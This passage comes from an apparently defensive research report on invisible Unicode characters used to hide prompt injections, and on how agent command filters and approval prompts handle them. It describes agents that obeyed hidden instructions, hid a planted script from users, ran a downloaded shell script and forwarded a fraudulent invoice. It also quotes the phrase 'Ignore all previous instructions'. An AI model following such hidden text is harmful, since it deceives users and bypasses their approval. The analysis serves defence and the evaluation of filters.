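| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.18 |

Cohen's h measures the distance between two proportions p₁ and p₂ as 2·arcsin(√p₁) − 2·arcsin(√p₂). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one, so the tool had a large effect on every model except GPT-4o-mini. Graves also reports odds ratios. GPT-5.2 has the highest, 186, mainly because it almost never complied without the tool. In percentage points, the three Claude models changed much more than GPT-5.2 did.

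A separate ranking in the paper gives lower figures, such as 47.4% for Sonnet and 10.3% for GPT-5.2. The ranking is labelled as covering runs with tools, but its figures appear to combine runs with and without them.

### Why a code tool matters

A model has to decode the message while it generates its answer, unless it has a tool for running code and can write a short program to do the decoding. To decode a tag, the program subtracts E0000 from the code point, so U+E0068 becomes U+0068, the letter h. For the zero-width code, it replaces each character with a 0 or a 1 and converts every eight digits into a letter. Computers do both without error, however long the message is. Graves found such explicit decoding code in most of the compliant answers from models with the tool.

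Coding agents nearly always have such a tool, since a shell can run Python. They also have ordinary reasons to use it on strange text. If a developer asked why a file that looks correct won't compile, a sensible agent would print the code points and, in doing so, decode any hidden message.

Models that had the tool but no hint, however, complied in only 0 to 11% of cases, depending on the model and encoding. With neither, no model complied in more than 1.1% of cases. Rates were highest, from 69% to 100%, when models had both. Claude Opus 4, for example, followed every instruction in tags when it had the tool and was given either the code points to look for or the full rules.

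An outsider who plants text in a web page or a bug report can't normally write the agent's system prompt. Graves therefore treats the results with hints as a measure of what models can decode, and the results without hints as a measure of how susceptible they are. This seems right. If a model learns from its system prompt that a message contains a hidden instruction and how to read it, the model could reasonably conclude that the developer wants it to follow the instruction. Graves also considers a stronger attacker who can influence the prompt, for instance through the description of a tool the agent loads.

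### Differences between models and between messages

Each encoding worked better on a different company's model. With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions in the zero-width code and almost none of those in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed 100% of the instructions in tag characters and 48% to 68% of those in the zero-width code. Graves suggests that OpenAI's tokenisers may merge tag characters while keeping zero-width characters distinct, and that Anthropic's may do the reverse.

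Gao and colleagues' figures count somewhat against this explanation, at least for older models. The variation selectors that GPT-4's tokeniser splits into bytes come just after the tags in Unicode, and their UTF-8 forms begin with the same two bytes, so it would be odd for a tokeniser to preserve one group and garble the other. GPT-5.2 also failed to decode tags even with complete decoding rules and a program to apply them, though it decoded the longer zero-width code. Perhaps something removed the tags before they reached the model.

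The wording of the hidden text also seemed to matter. Claude Opus 4 followed 32.0% of the polite instructions but only 23.9% of those that began "Ignore all previous instructions". For GPT-5.2, the rates were 11.8% and 6.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 followed only 43.7% of the polite instructions but 59.6% of the others, an increase Graves attributes to their more forceful wording.

But the comparison is uneven, because the aggressive wording always came with complete decoding rules, while the figures for the polite wording include cases with partial hints or none. Sonnet may therefore have complied more often with the aggressive wording simply because it had more help. The same imbalance strengthens the result for Opus and GPT-5.2, which complied less with the aggressive wording despite the extra help. Their training against the most familiar prompt injection phrase probably had some effect.

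The automatic grading is another weakness. On control questions, which had no hidden text, the program marked only 62% to 90% of the answers correct. Claude Haiku's score fell from 82% to 62% when it had the tool, and Graves attributes the drop to long answers that the word search handled badly. The grading could also misjudge a cautious model, because an answer that quoted the hidden word to warn the user about it, but didn't answer the trivia question, would count as compliance.

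### Newer models

All five models in Graves's experiment have successors. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) reports the most recent direct tests. It describes a program meant to help teachers detect students who paste an assignment into a chatbot and hand in the answer unread. The program adds an instruction to the assignment, written in tag characters, telling the model to begin with a reminder about academic honesty and end with a fixed phrase that the teacher can search for.

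On 5 August 2026 they sent two such assignments three times each to xAI's Grok 4.5 and to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each model followed the invisible instruction in all six of its trials, although nobody had told it that the text contained one. GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's chat product, gave no sign of having received the instruction. Claude Opus 5 read it but didn't follow it, and opened its reply by warning the user about the hidden characters and summarising the instruction.

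These samples are small, but they make Graves's low figures for models without hints look less reassuring. The two studies' results also differ for Claude 4. Without tools or hints, the Claude 4 models followed Graves's instructions in at most 1.1% of cases. Aiersilan and colleagues rate Claude 3, 3.5 and 4 as "high", their label for models that comply in every trial, though they based their ratings partly on other people's reports.

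The difference may be due to the message. Graves's hidden text told the model to give a wrong answer, which conflicts directly with the user's question, whereas a model can add a reminder and a closing phrase to a correct answer. The teachers' message was also longer, which gave the model more of the pattern to recognise. Aiersilan and colleagues also tested the Claude models through an ordinary chat product, where the company may supply its own tools and instructions. Neither study varied these factors separately, so 1.1% is not necessarily an upper limit for other kinds of hidden instruction.

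The August tests also included requests a student might add to defend against hidden text. When the student told the model to ignore any instructions inside the pasted assignment, the hidden phrase appeared in 2 of 17 valid trials across the three models. Marking the assignment as data worked about as well, and the phrase appeared in 1 of 16 trials.

A visible request for an answer, without reminders or a closing line, had less effect. Grok 4.5 obeyed the invisible instruction in five of six trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all six, while Gemini 3.6 Flash never did. In Grok's chat product, which displays some of the model's reasoning, the model identified the conflict between the two instructions and followed the invisible one. All three models could read the hidden text, so that ability clearly did not determine whether they obeyed it. They resisted it more reliably when the user had said which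 text had authority.

Coding agents usually get an outsider's text from a file or a command's output rather than from the user's message, so vendors can mark it as data. An agent would probably obey hidden instructions less often than these chatbots did, but neither study tested this setup.

### What developers remove

A developer can prevent this for a given set of characters by deleting them before the tokeniser runs. Evidence of which characters the major companies delete comes mainly from outsiders' tests. Aiersilan and colleagues infer that OpenAI strips tags in ChatGPT, because GPT-4 models obeyed the hidden instruction and the newer GPT-5 models never responded to it. They also cite two reports from 2025 that ChatGPT removes the characters. Graves's results for GPT-5.2 are consistent with this, but Graves used OpenAI's programming interface, so filtering would explain those results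 only if OpenAI also removes the characters there.

According to one of those reports, Google does not consider hidden tags a security issue and has no plans to remove them for Gemini. The Gemini models' perfect compliance in August is consistent with that.

If a model doesn't respond to hidden text, that alone doesn't show whether its developer filters the text. Aiersilan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, received the tags but never acted on them, while the larger Qwen3 followed them every time. They believe Meta's Llama models don't act on the tags because their tokenisers lose them. That is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1's tokeniser kept every variation selector. Llama may have received the tags but been unable to interpret them, or its hosting service may have removed them.

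Nakibly and Babo tested some newer models on instructions that attackers had hidden in HTML comments, so the models had no invisible characters to decode. They replayed 43 real attacks from GitHub against five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The smallest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, carried out eight of the attacks, and the other four carried out none.

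## Where have hidden characters turned up in practice?

Evidence about hidden characters comes in three grades. The first is a demonstration, in which researchers plant the text themselves and run the agent on their own machines, which shows only that an attack can work. The second is a planted file or message found in real use, which shows that an attacker thought the method worth trying, though it may never have succeeded. The third is proof that an attack harmed someone.

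The two cases below that involve coding agents are demonstrations. A fraud campaign in October 2026 used invisible instructions against email agents, but no victims were reported. Invisible characters caused proven harm in the GlassWorm malware, where they hid program code from people rather than giving instructions to an agent.

### Rules files, March 2025

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes how the security firm Pillar Security hid instructions in a rules file. A rules file contains a project's standing instructions to a coding agent, such as coding standards. The code editor Cursor typically keeps these files in a folder inside the project, so everyone working on the project shares them. Developers also copy them from public collections.

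Pillar's file looked like harmless advice on writing web pages, but it also contained instructions in invisible characters. When the researchers asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page, the page it produced loaded a script from a site that an attacker could control. The hidden instructions had described the script as a security requirement and told the agent not to mention it, and the agent's reply left it out. The researchers repeated the attack in GitHub Copilot.

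A developer who opened the file couldn't see the extra text, and neither could a reviewer on the GitHub page where maintainers approve changes. Only the instruction was hidden, although Karliner calls the attack "virtually invisible". The script was an ordinary line in the finished web page, where a developer who read the code could have found it. Karliner doesn't report how often the attack failed.

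Pillar told Cursor about the problem on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and on 8 March, after receiving more detail, it maintained that the product had no vulnerability. GitHub answered on 12 March, the day it received the report, that users are responsible for reviewing Copilot's suggestions. Both answers rely on users being able to review what they accept, which is reasonable for Copilot's visible suggestions but not for hidden text in a rules file.

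GitHub (2025) later announced, on 1 May, that its website would display a warning on files containing hidden Unicode text, and referred readers to Pillar's research. It advised them to open such a file in an editor that shows hidden characters and check whether those characters are necessary. The warning helps people who view the file on the website, but GitHub didn't announce that it would remove the characters, so an agent would presumably still receive them.

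According to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, Sourcegraph fixed a similar problem in its coding agent Amp, which used to interpret tag characters as instructions.

### Skill files, February 2026

Skill files are reusable prompt templates for agents and can come with scripts. Johann Rehberger wanted to know whether a backdoor in a skill could survive human review. In Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, he added an instruction in tag characters to a secure programming skill from OpenAI's curated collection. A person reading the altered file would have seen only the original advice.

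When a user invoked the skill in Claude Code, the agent printed a fixed phrase, then ran a shell command that downloaded and executed a script from Rehberger's website. A real attacker could have put almost anything in that script. Rehberger also got the attack working in GitHub Copilot with a Claude 4.5 model.

The demonstration was easier to carry out because Claude Code was set to approve shell commands automatically. Normally, it would have asked the user for approval. The tag characters hid the instruction in the skill file, but the command the agent proposed was in ordinary letters, so a command filter or an attentive person could have stopped it.

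When Rehberger tried again on 10 February 2026, Claude Code consistently detected the invisible characters and refused. Anthropic had apparently changed something within the week, but Rehberger couldn't tell whether the change was deliberate. Claude's web version had no such protection for skills when Rehberger checked it at about the same time. Rehberger says the major model vendors had received several reports about tag characters over the previous two years.

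### Invoice emails, October 2026

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a fraud campaign that the email security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails contained a hidden instruction for AI agents. The senders posed as chief executives or co-founders of the target company and usually wrote to its financial controller, who oversees the accounts. They attached an invoice for about $88,000 in the name of a cybersecurity company, invented an earlier email exchange, and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire.

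The controller saw what looked like an ordinary request for payment. The email's HTML also contained an invisible section with an instruction in tag characters, which told an agent to forward the message and its attachment, unchanged, to what appeared to be the company's accounts payable address. If an agent had obeyed, accounts payable would have received the invoice from a colleague's mailbox.

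This planted message was found in use, but Trent mentions no victim and no agent that forwarded the email. When Sublime tested several models, some showed no sign of the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and others identified the injection and recommended reporting the message. An agent that can only summarise email could not have carried out the instruction.

Trent reports no response from the makers of email agents. Sublime detected the messages with its own product, which looked for tag characters and familiar signs of fraud, such as a financial request from an unknown sender. The company has a commercial interest in publicising such attacks, but it acknowledges on its product page, *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, that there is "no complete technical solution" to prompt injection.

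The instruction to forward a message was unusual. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections Sublime had seen in use were meant to make security software classify a malicious email as harmless. Another researcher told the technology news site IT Brew about phishing emails with reassuring text in a font too small for people to see. The researcher had found "a few dozen" cases in one week but had not seen the trick work.

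### Invisible characters with no message for an AI

Microsoft found a much larger email campaign in which the senders had inserted a single tag character into words such as "funding", so that filters searching for those words would miss them. Its researchers had written a search for messages with hidden instructions to AI models. On 9 February 2026, the number of matches rose from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million, and it later peaked at 2.37 million. The researchers examined a sample and found no instructions in it.

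These messages were also planted in actual use, but the intended target was the spam filter. The disguise seems to have achieved little against Microsoft's own product, because checks that didn't depend on the tag characters, such as sender reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages. The high-volume phase lasted until 15 May.

GlassWorm, the case with proven harm, is malware that the security firm Koi Security reported in October 2025 in extensions, or add-ons, for the code editor VS Code. The attackers had encoded the malicious code in invisible characters, so a person inspecting the file saw blank space. According to SecurityWeek's *Supply Chain Attack Targets VS Code Extensions With ‘GlassWorm’ Malware*, the code was meant to steal passwords and access tokens for GitHub and the JavaScript package registry npm, take money from cryptocurrency wallets, and install software that let the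 attackers control the machine remotely.

Koi Security (2025) found an exposed entry point on the attackers' server and obtained a partial list of victims, which included dozens of developers and organisations and a government body in the Middle East. Koi also cites a report from another firm, Aikido Security, that the attackers had used stolen GitHub credentials to add invisible code to other projects. The accompanying visible changes looked like normal development work and appeared to have been written by an AI model.

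How GlassWorm spread, and how far, is disputed. Koi called it a self-propagating worm, meaning malware that spreads by itself. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, the marketplace that had distributed the extensions, disagreed in its *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025). It said GlassWorm was not a worm in the traditional sense, because it stole credentials that the attackers could use to reach more victims but did not spread autonomously. The foundation also said that bots had inflated the reported figure of 35,800 downloads.

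The foundation declared the incident closed on 21 October, but on 6 November Koi found three more infected extensions, with 9,700 downloads between them. Koi counted these as about 10,000 infections, but the same objection about bots applies. Almost a year later, *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, 2026) reported two more malicious extensions linked to GlassWorm, which belonged to a group with thousands of installations.

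### How common are hidden instructions?

No one has a good count of instructions written in invisible characters in repositories, skill collections or email, so the share that is malicious is unknown. The closest figures come from larger searches that covered several kinds of hidden or harmful text. The table's GitHub figures are from Nakibly and Babo, and its skill figures are from *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

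| Collection | Searched | Flagged | Malicious | Methods of hiding covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub issues, pull requests and comments | 142.7 million items | 2,281 items | 43 | HTML comments only |
| READMEs of popular GitHub projects | 2 million files | 107 projects | 4 | HTML comments, invisible characters and two others |
| Two public skill registries | 98,380 skills | 4,287 skills | 157 | HTML comments and invisible characters, as one of 14 suspicious patterns |

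Hidden text is common on GitHub. After Nakibly and Babo removed the routine markers left by automated tools, 4.9 million issues, pull requests and comments, or 3.4% of the total, still contained some. Most of it was notes to human editors, disabled text and other markers. Only the 2,281 items in the table had hidden text addressed to an AI, and in two thirds of those a project was coordinating its own agents. In others, the text contained instructions for agents on how to write their reviews, or to stay out of parts of a form meant for people.

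The 43 attacks make up less than 2% of the flagged items and about one in 3.3 million of all items searched. More than half targeted a maintainer's own agents. One in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had evidently studied the project first.

The search covered only HTML comments, so none of the 43 relied on invisible characters alone. Nakibly and Babo say HTML comments carry almost all the hidden text in issues, pull requests and comments. If so, invisible characters are rare in these places, but the study doesn't measure how rare. Without a check against each project's templates, the researchers would have blamed the wrong author for 60% of the findings their classifier had confirmed, because the hidden text came from a template the project supplied.

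Besides searching for patterns, Liu and colleagues ran all 4,287 flagged skills in isolated environments containing fake passwords and keys, and recorded what each one did. They inspected the 762 that behaved suspiciously by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, which is under 4% of the flagged skills and 0.16% of the whole collection.

At least one of the 157 confirmed skills contained hidden instructions, since every pattern except network scanning appeared among them. But the hidden-instruction pattern covers both HTML comments and invisible characters, so counting its matches would not show how many skills used invisible characters. The researchers also didn't run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and some of those could contain well-hidden instructions.

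Rehberger searched two skill collections, OpenAI's and one for OpenClaw, for invisible characters. Both contained some, mostly parts of emoji, along with a few test cases for security scanners. None formed an obvious instruction. This is the most direct evidence about skills, although Rehberger doesn't say how many files the search covered.

Attackers may have little need for invisible text in skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills found in use, and 86.3% of them relied on a fake prerequisite, which is harmful software presented as something the skill needs. However, two accounts published 81% of the 703, so the percentages largely describe the habits of a few people. Liu and colleagues' figures have the same problem, since one operator was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills they confirmed.

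The malicious share of emails containing tag characters can change overnight. Microsoft's first search for these characters kept matching the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. After Microsoft excluded the flags, the remaining matches were mostly harmless traces of email systems, or messages from researchers testing or forwarding such characters. Then the phishing campaign began, and its senders accounted for about 96% of the volume. The normal daily volume is uncertain, because Microsoft puts it in the low thousands of messages in one place but gives 21,000 for the last day before the campaign in another.

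Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) reported only a handful of documented victims of prompt injection, whether visible or hidden. The true number could be higher, since a hidden instruction can include an order to keep quiet, as Pillar's did, and the victim may have no reason to search for invisible text.

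## How do filters decode or normalise text before judging it?

A filter can undo many disguises by converting text to a standard form before searching it, a step called normalisation. In a web page or bug report, this mostly means handling unusual characters. In a shell command, it means splitting and decoding the line as the shell would. The result is useful only if it matches what the model or the shell will read.

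### Standardise first, then check

Suppose a filter blocks any text containing "hello" and also deletes zero-width spaces. It receives "hello" with a zero-width space after the e. The outcome depends on the order of the two steps:

| Order | Text the filter searches | Match | Text it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, then delete | `he[U+200B]llo` | No | `hello` |
| Delete, then search | `hello` | Yes | None |

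If a filter checks text before cleaning it, the cleaning can put together the word the filter was meant to block. This can happen by accident if one developer installs a filter and another later adds a cleaning step after it.

A filter can also search a cleaned copy of the text and pass on the original, so if the search finds nothing, the next program receives text that the filter never checked. GitLab Advisory Database's *system.run approval identity mismatch could execute a different binary than displayed* (2026) describes a similar flaw in OpenClaw. Before asking the user to approve a command, OpenClaw trimmed the spaces from the ends of each word, but then ran the untrimmed version. A program's file name can end in a space, so the command could start a different program from the one the user saw.

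The filter should also decode text exactly as many times as the receiving program will. Between `$'` and the closing quotation mark, Bash turns two backslashes into one ordinary backslash, so `$'\\x68\\x69'` means the eight characters `\x68\x69`. A filter that kept decoding until nothing changed would get "hi". That would be a false positive for `echo` but correct for `printf`, which decodes the codes again.

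Two checks inside one product can also treat the same text differently. In OpenClaw, a paired device reports its platform, which affects the commands it may run. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *Unicode canonicalization drift in node metadata policy classification could broaden node allowlists* (2026), a device could write its platform in look-alike characters. The check that compared the reported platform with the recorded one accepted it, but the check that chose the allowlist classified it differently and could permit more commands. The developers made the normalisation stricter and gave unknown platforms a shorter default allowlist.

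A filter can't always determine how the receiver will read a command, but it can check several plausible readings. A cautious filter blocks the command if a deny rule matches any reading, and approves it only if the allow rules cover every reading. The code editor Zed partly follows this approach. According to Zed's *Tool Permissions*, its agent checks both the raw command and each of its parsed parts against a few built-in deny rules.

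Claude Code makes a similar distinction when a command begins by setting a variable, as in `NODE_ENV=test npm test`. According to Anthropic, a deny rule still matches the command no matter which variable is set, while an allow rule matches only if the variable is on a list of known safe ones. This caution causes some extra prompts and refusals for harmless commands.

### What Unicode normalisation changes

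Unicode has more than one way to write some text. The letter é, for example, can be a single code point, U+00E9, or a plain e followed by a combining accent, U+0301. The standard defines the two as equivalent, and its normalisation forms convert text to one or the other. NFC, the most common form, uses the single code point where one exists.

NFKC does the same and also replaces compatibility characters, which are variants of ordinary characters that Unicode includes largely because older character sets had them. Fullwidth letters, which are Latin letters as wide as a Chinese character, are one example.

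| Text | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| e followed by U+0301 | é | é |
| ｈｅｌｌｏ in fullwidth letters | Unchanged | hello |
| A non-breaking space | Unchanged | An ordinary space |
| "hello" containing a zero-width space | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| "hello" in tag characters | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| "hello" with a Cyrillic о | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Neither form removes zero-width spaces, joiners, direction controls, variation selectors or tags. These characters can affect line breaks, spelling or appearance, so text with them isn't equivalent to text without them. Unicode defines a stronger form for comparing identifiers, NFKC_Casefold, which also ignores differences in capitalisation and deletes the default ignorable characters.

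Look-alike letters from other alphabets need another method, because a Cyrillic о is a different letter from a Latin o. The Unicode Consortium publishes a table of easily confused characters. Software can use it to replace each letter in two words with a standard look-alike, then compare the results. This helps detect when one name imitates another, but it would garble ordinary Russian text.

NFKC loses information too. It turns 2⁵, which is 32, into 25. A filter can safely apply NFKC to a copy that it searches for forbidden words, but an agent that received only the normalised text might get the arithmetic wrong. Shells don't apply NFKC, so Bash doesn't run `echo` when someone types the name in fullwidth letters. A filter that normalised the name and approved it as `echo` would have approved a program that the shell will not run.

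OpenClaw (2026) reports in its release notes for version 2026.3.12 that its agent now normalises compatibility characters and then strips invisible ones before checking a command for obfuscation. Previously, fullwidth and zero-width characters could keep the check from detecting a disguised command. Both steps are needed because NFKC normalisation alone leaves zero-width characters in place.

The improved check doesn't cover every session. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026), the agent adds no separate check for obfuscated commands in "YOLO mode", which runs commands without asking for approval. In April 2026, YOLO mode was the default for commands that run directly on the user's machine.

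### Four ways to treat invisible characters

A filter that finds an invisible character can delete it, show it as a visible code, reject the whole text, or pass the text on unchanged with a warning. The table shows what each option does to "hello" with a zero-width space after the e.

| Treatment | What the next reader receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | `hello` | Damages some legitimate text |
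| Show | `he\u{200B}llo` | Still carries any hidden message |
| Reject | Nothing | Blocks legitimate text |
| Warn | The original text and a notice | Relies on the reader to act |

Deleting hidden characters protects a model best, because the model can't follow an instruction it never receives. Deleting tag characters does little harm, since a filter can keep those in valid flag emoji and remove the rest. Joiners are harder to remove without damage, because some words in Indian languages need them for correct spelling and many emoji are simpler ones linked by joiners.

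A coding agent that rewrites a file from a cleaned copy may also remove characters from lines that nobody asked it to change. A test for a program that handles Persian, for example, could stop testing what its author intended. If the deletion is silent, the user doesn't learn that someone planted a message.

Deleting hidden characters can hide a message from the filter. If someone writes "hello" in Unicode tag characters, deleting them leaves the filter nothing to search. This is harmless if the model receives the same cleaned text. But if the model receives the original, the filter should convert the tag characters in its own copy to ordinary letters and search the result.

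Visible codes are more useful to people than to models. A reviewer who sees `\u{E0068}\u{E0069}` in a README knows that something is wrong, and a long message is hard to overlook because each hidden letter takes up nine characters. But a model may recognise the codes as "hi" or decode them with a short program.

Rejecting the text is the simplest treatment and never changes its meaning. However, any outsider who can file a bug report could then stop a maintainer's agent from reading it by adding one invisible character. Rejection is more practical for text with a narrow purpose, such as a command name, which rarely needs such characters.

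GitHub's notice on files with hidden characters and Claude Code's injection detector leave the text unchanged and warn the reader. A warning may not change a model's behaviour, although marking pasted text as data helped considerably in the chatbot trials by Aiersilan and colleagues.

It therefore makes sense to give the model and people different versions of the same text. A harness can delete stray tags from what the model receives, show their codes to people, and keep the joiners that some languages and emoji need. A developer whose work involves examining hidden characters would need a way to turn the deletion off.

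Any of these treatments must cover every route by which text enters the prompt, including some that don't look like documents. OSV's *Unsanitized CWD path injection into LLM prompts* (2026) describes how OpenClaw copied the current folder's name into its system prompt without cleaning it. Folder names can contain line breaks and invisible characters, so an attacker who got the agent to run in a specially named folder could place instructions in a part of the prompt that outsiders normally can't reach.

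### Reading a command as the shell would

A command filter can do better than search the raw line if it includes a parser. Consider this harmless command:

`timeout 5 echo h"ello" && echo "$(date)" > note.txt`

The first half prints "hello" and would stop the program after five seconds if it were still running. If that succeeds, the second half writes the current date to a file. A parser-based check handles it in six steps:

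| Step | Result | What the filter still can't know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the line into words and resolve the quotation marks | `h"ello"` becomes `hello` | Whether the shell follows exactly the same grammar |
| 2. Separate the chained commands | One command before `&&` and one after it | Whether the first will succeed, so that the second runs |
| 3. Remove wrappers | `timeout 5 echo hello` becomes `echo hello` | Whether an unfamiliar program also runs its arguments as a command |
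| 4. Examine nested commands | `date` | What `date` will print |
| 5. Mark values known only at run time | `"$(date)"` | The value itself |
| 6. Apply the rules, and fail closed on the rest | Run, ask or refuse | Whether an allowed program will do only what the user expects |

Step 1 requires a grammar for each shell. Codex and Microsoft's VS Code both use tree-sitter, an open-source parser that turns code into a tree showing which parts belong together. According to Microsoft's *Terminal Issues*, last edited in December 2025, VS Code uses one grammar for PowerShell and the Bash grammar for every other shell. Microsoft warns that the editor may approve something unexpected in zsh, the standard shell on Macs, because its syntax differs from Bash's in places.

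For step 2, Anthropic lists seven command separators that Claude Code recognises, including `&&`, the semicolon and the line break. A chain of commands runs without a prompt only if every part is allowed, while a deny rule applies if it matches any part. Users therefore see more prompts. If a user has allowed `npm run lint` but not `npm run build`, a command that joins the two needs approval. When the user approves a chain permanently, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five.

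A wrapper is a program that runs another program, as `timeout` does in the example. Claude Code removes eight wrappers but leaves others, such as `watch`, in place. In Manual mode, it asks about the ones it leaves even if an allow rule begins with the wrapper's name.

The built-in list can't include every development tool that runs other commands. Anthropic warns that an allow rule for such a tool covers any command the tool is given to run, and recommends rules that name both the tool and the command it runs. This is safer, but the user needs a new rule for each command.

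Products differ most at step 4. Claude Code applies its deny and ask rules inside command substitutions, loops and subshells (separate copies of the shell). For example, a rule that requires approval for `git clean`, which deletes files that git isn't tracking, still applies inside `$(...)`. OpenClaw is stricter. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, its allowlist mode rejects all command substitution, even inside double quotation marks. A developer would have to approve the harmless date command in the example separately or write it another way.

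At step 5, the filter must decide which unknown values matter. Claude Code doesn't ask before running `ls *.ts`, which lists files ending in `.ts`, because every `ls` option is read-only. It does ask when an unquoted file-name pattern follows `find`, because the shell could expand the pattern into something `find` treats as an option to delete files. It also asks before a command changes `PATH`, the list of folders where the shell looks for programs, or `IFS`, the characters at which the shell splits words, because either change could alter what a later command does.

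OpenClaw prevents shell expansion altogether for a few simple text tools, such as `head` and `wc`. When one of these runs under the special rules for safe programs, OpenClaw passes its arguments as literal text, so `*` remains an asterisk and `$HOME` remains five characters. The filter then doesn't have to predict what the shell would substitute. This works only for commands that don't need expansion. OpenClaw also restricts these tools to text arriving from another program, so they can't open files by name.

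### When the parser gives up

A filter that fails closed refuses a command it can't interpret or asks for approval. In Manual mode, for example, Claude Code always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters because its analysis doesn't handle them. It also treats a chain that ends in `&&` as impossible to parse, so an allow rule for the first part doesn't approve the whole line.

Codex splits only much simpler scripts. OpenAI explains that the script must consist of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If it contains a variable, substitution, redirection, file-name pattern or loop, Codex treats the entire script as one call to the shell. Even `echo hello > note.txt` is too complex to split. With this design, the filter has to handle far less Bash syntax, and there are fewer cases where it could interpret a command differently from the shell, but many ordinary commands go to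 the fallback.

Treating the script as one call is cautious for allow rules, because permission to run `git add` doesn't extend to a longer script that includes it. But rules that forbid a command can't match it inside an unsplit script either, so the outcome depends on what Codex does with unlisted commands. A user who adds a general allow rule for the shell itself also allows every such script.

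A filter that fails closed by asking for approval needs someone to answer. According to OpenClaw's manual, a command that needs approval is refused by default if no approval screen is available, but YOLO mode changes this fallback to allow everything. Claude Code also has a mode that skips permission prompts, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments. Users approve nearly all requests, so asking about every redirection may mostly get them used to approving without reading.

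### Four products compared

The following table summarises what the vendors document about their own rules. For VS Code, it describes sessions that use Microsoft's Copilot agent.

| | Claude Code | Codex | VS Code | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of a rule | Command text, with `*` for any text | List of the first words | Beginning of a command, or a search pattern | Search pattern |
| Chained commands | Checks each part | Checks each part of simple scripts | Checks each part by default | Checks each part |
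| Strictest result of a user's rule | Block | Block | Ask | Block |
| Response to difficult syntax | Asks in Manual mode | Treats the script as one command | May offer only one-time approval | Offers to save a rule only if it can extract a safe pattern |

The search patterns in Zed and VS Code are regular expressions, a notation for describing sets of strings that is flexible but easy to get wrong. Zed's manual recommends `\brm\b` for the file-deleting command `rm`, because the `\b` at each end prevents a match inside "storm". The manual warns that a typing mistake in a deny pattern can block legitimate actions, and Zed includes a tool for testing patterns. Codex lets users attach examples that should and shouldn't match a rule, and checks them when it loads the rule.

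Products also differ in when a user's rule can force a prompt. In Claude Code, users can require approval even for `echo` and other commands that normally run without a prompt. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that VS Code may approve a read-only or sandboxed command before checking the user's rules, in which case no rule can force a prompt.

Microsoft describes its command matching as "best effort". In *Explicitly call out somewhere the limitations of terminal auto approve* (2025), VS Code developer Tyriar asked for documentation stating that the editor may miss sub-commands and that the default rules can't guarantee that nothing unexpected will run. Anthropic and Microsoft both recommend a sandbox to enforce limits that must hold however the command is written.

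These descriptions come from the vendors' manuals and developers, and they cover design, not error rates. According to them, Claude Code's parser handles the most complicated commands and Codex's relies on the fewest assumptions. Only a test on the same set of commands would show which misjudges fewer.

### Showing the approver what will run

If a filter sends a command to a person, the person can judge only what is on the screen. The screen therefore has to show exactly the command that the harness will run, including characters that are normally invisible.

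OpenClaw corrected two faults of this kind in March 2026. Its approval screen had sometimes replaced the command with text extracted from it, which could differ from the command itself. According to OSV (2026), version 2026.3.11 tied each approval to the exact list of words OpenClaw would execute and kept the extracted text only as a secondary preview.

The next version, which OpenClaw Report (2026) dates to 12 March, made invisible characters visible in approval prompts. The code change, OpenClaw's *Security*, adds a function that replaces each character from Unicode's "format" category in the displayed text with its code point. This category includes the zero-width space, the joiners, the direction controls and the tags. One of the developers' tests uses a script whose name has a zero-width space before `.sh`, and the approver now sees `\u{200B}` there.

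OpenClaw changes only the displayed command. It stores the original and runs that if the user approves it. Deleting the hidden character from the display would mislead the user, because the names with and without it belong to different files. Running the displayed version wouldn't work, because the shell would look for a file whose name contained the visible code.

An approver who sees the exact command may still not see the contents of a script it runs, and someone could change the script between approval and execution. According to OpenClaw's manual, the agent tries to identify the file and record its state at approval, and refuses to run the command if the file has changed. It also refuses a command that starts an interpreter if it can't identify exactly one local file for that command. The manual calls this protection best effort because interpreters can load code in too many ways for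 OpenClaw to follow them all.

Permanent approval is also a problem because the user agrees to commands that don't exist yet. Claude Code offers its "don't ask again" option only if the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow.

OpenClaw Report's summary of the March change, "what you approve is what runs", was too optimistic. NVD's *CVE-2026-35651*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes how terminal control codes in a tool's title could still alter what an approval prompt displayed. In July, GitLab Advisory Database's *Exec approval display truncation could hide the command being approved* (2026) reported that OpenClaw could shorten a very long command on the approval screen and then run all of it.

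## Can obfuscated input be refused outright without blocking honest work?

A filter can sometimes refuse a disguised command because of the disguise, without working out what the command means. The strictest form is a hard denial, which no approval, user setting or unattended mode can override. Ideally, such a rule would never block a legitimate command. How often it does depends mostly on which characters it looks for and where in the command it looks.

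### The argument for refusal

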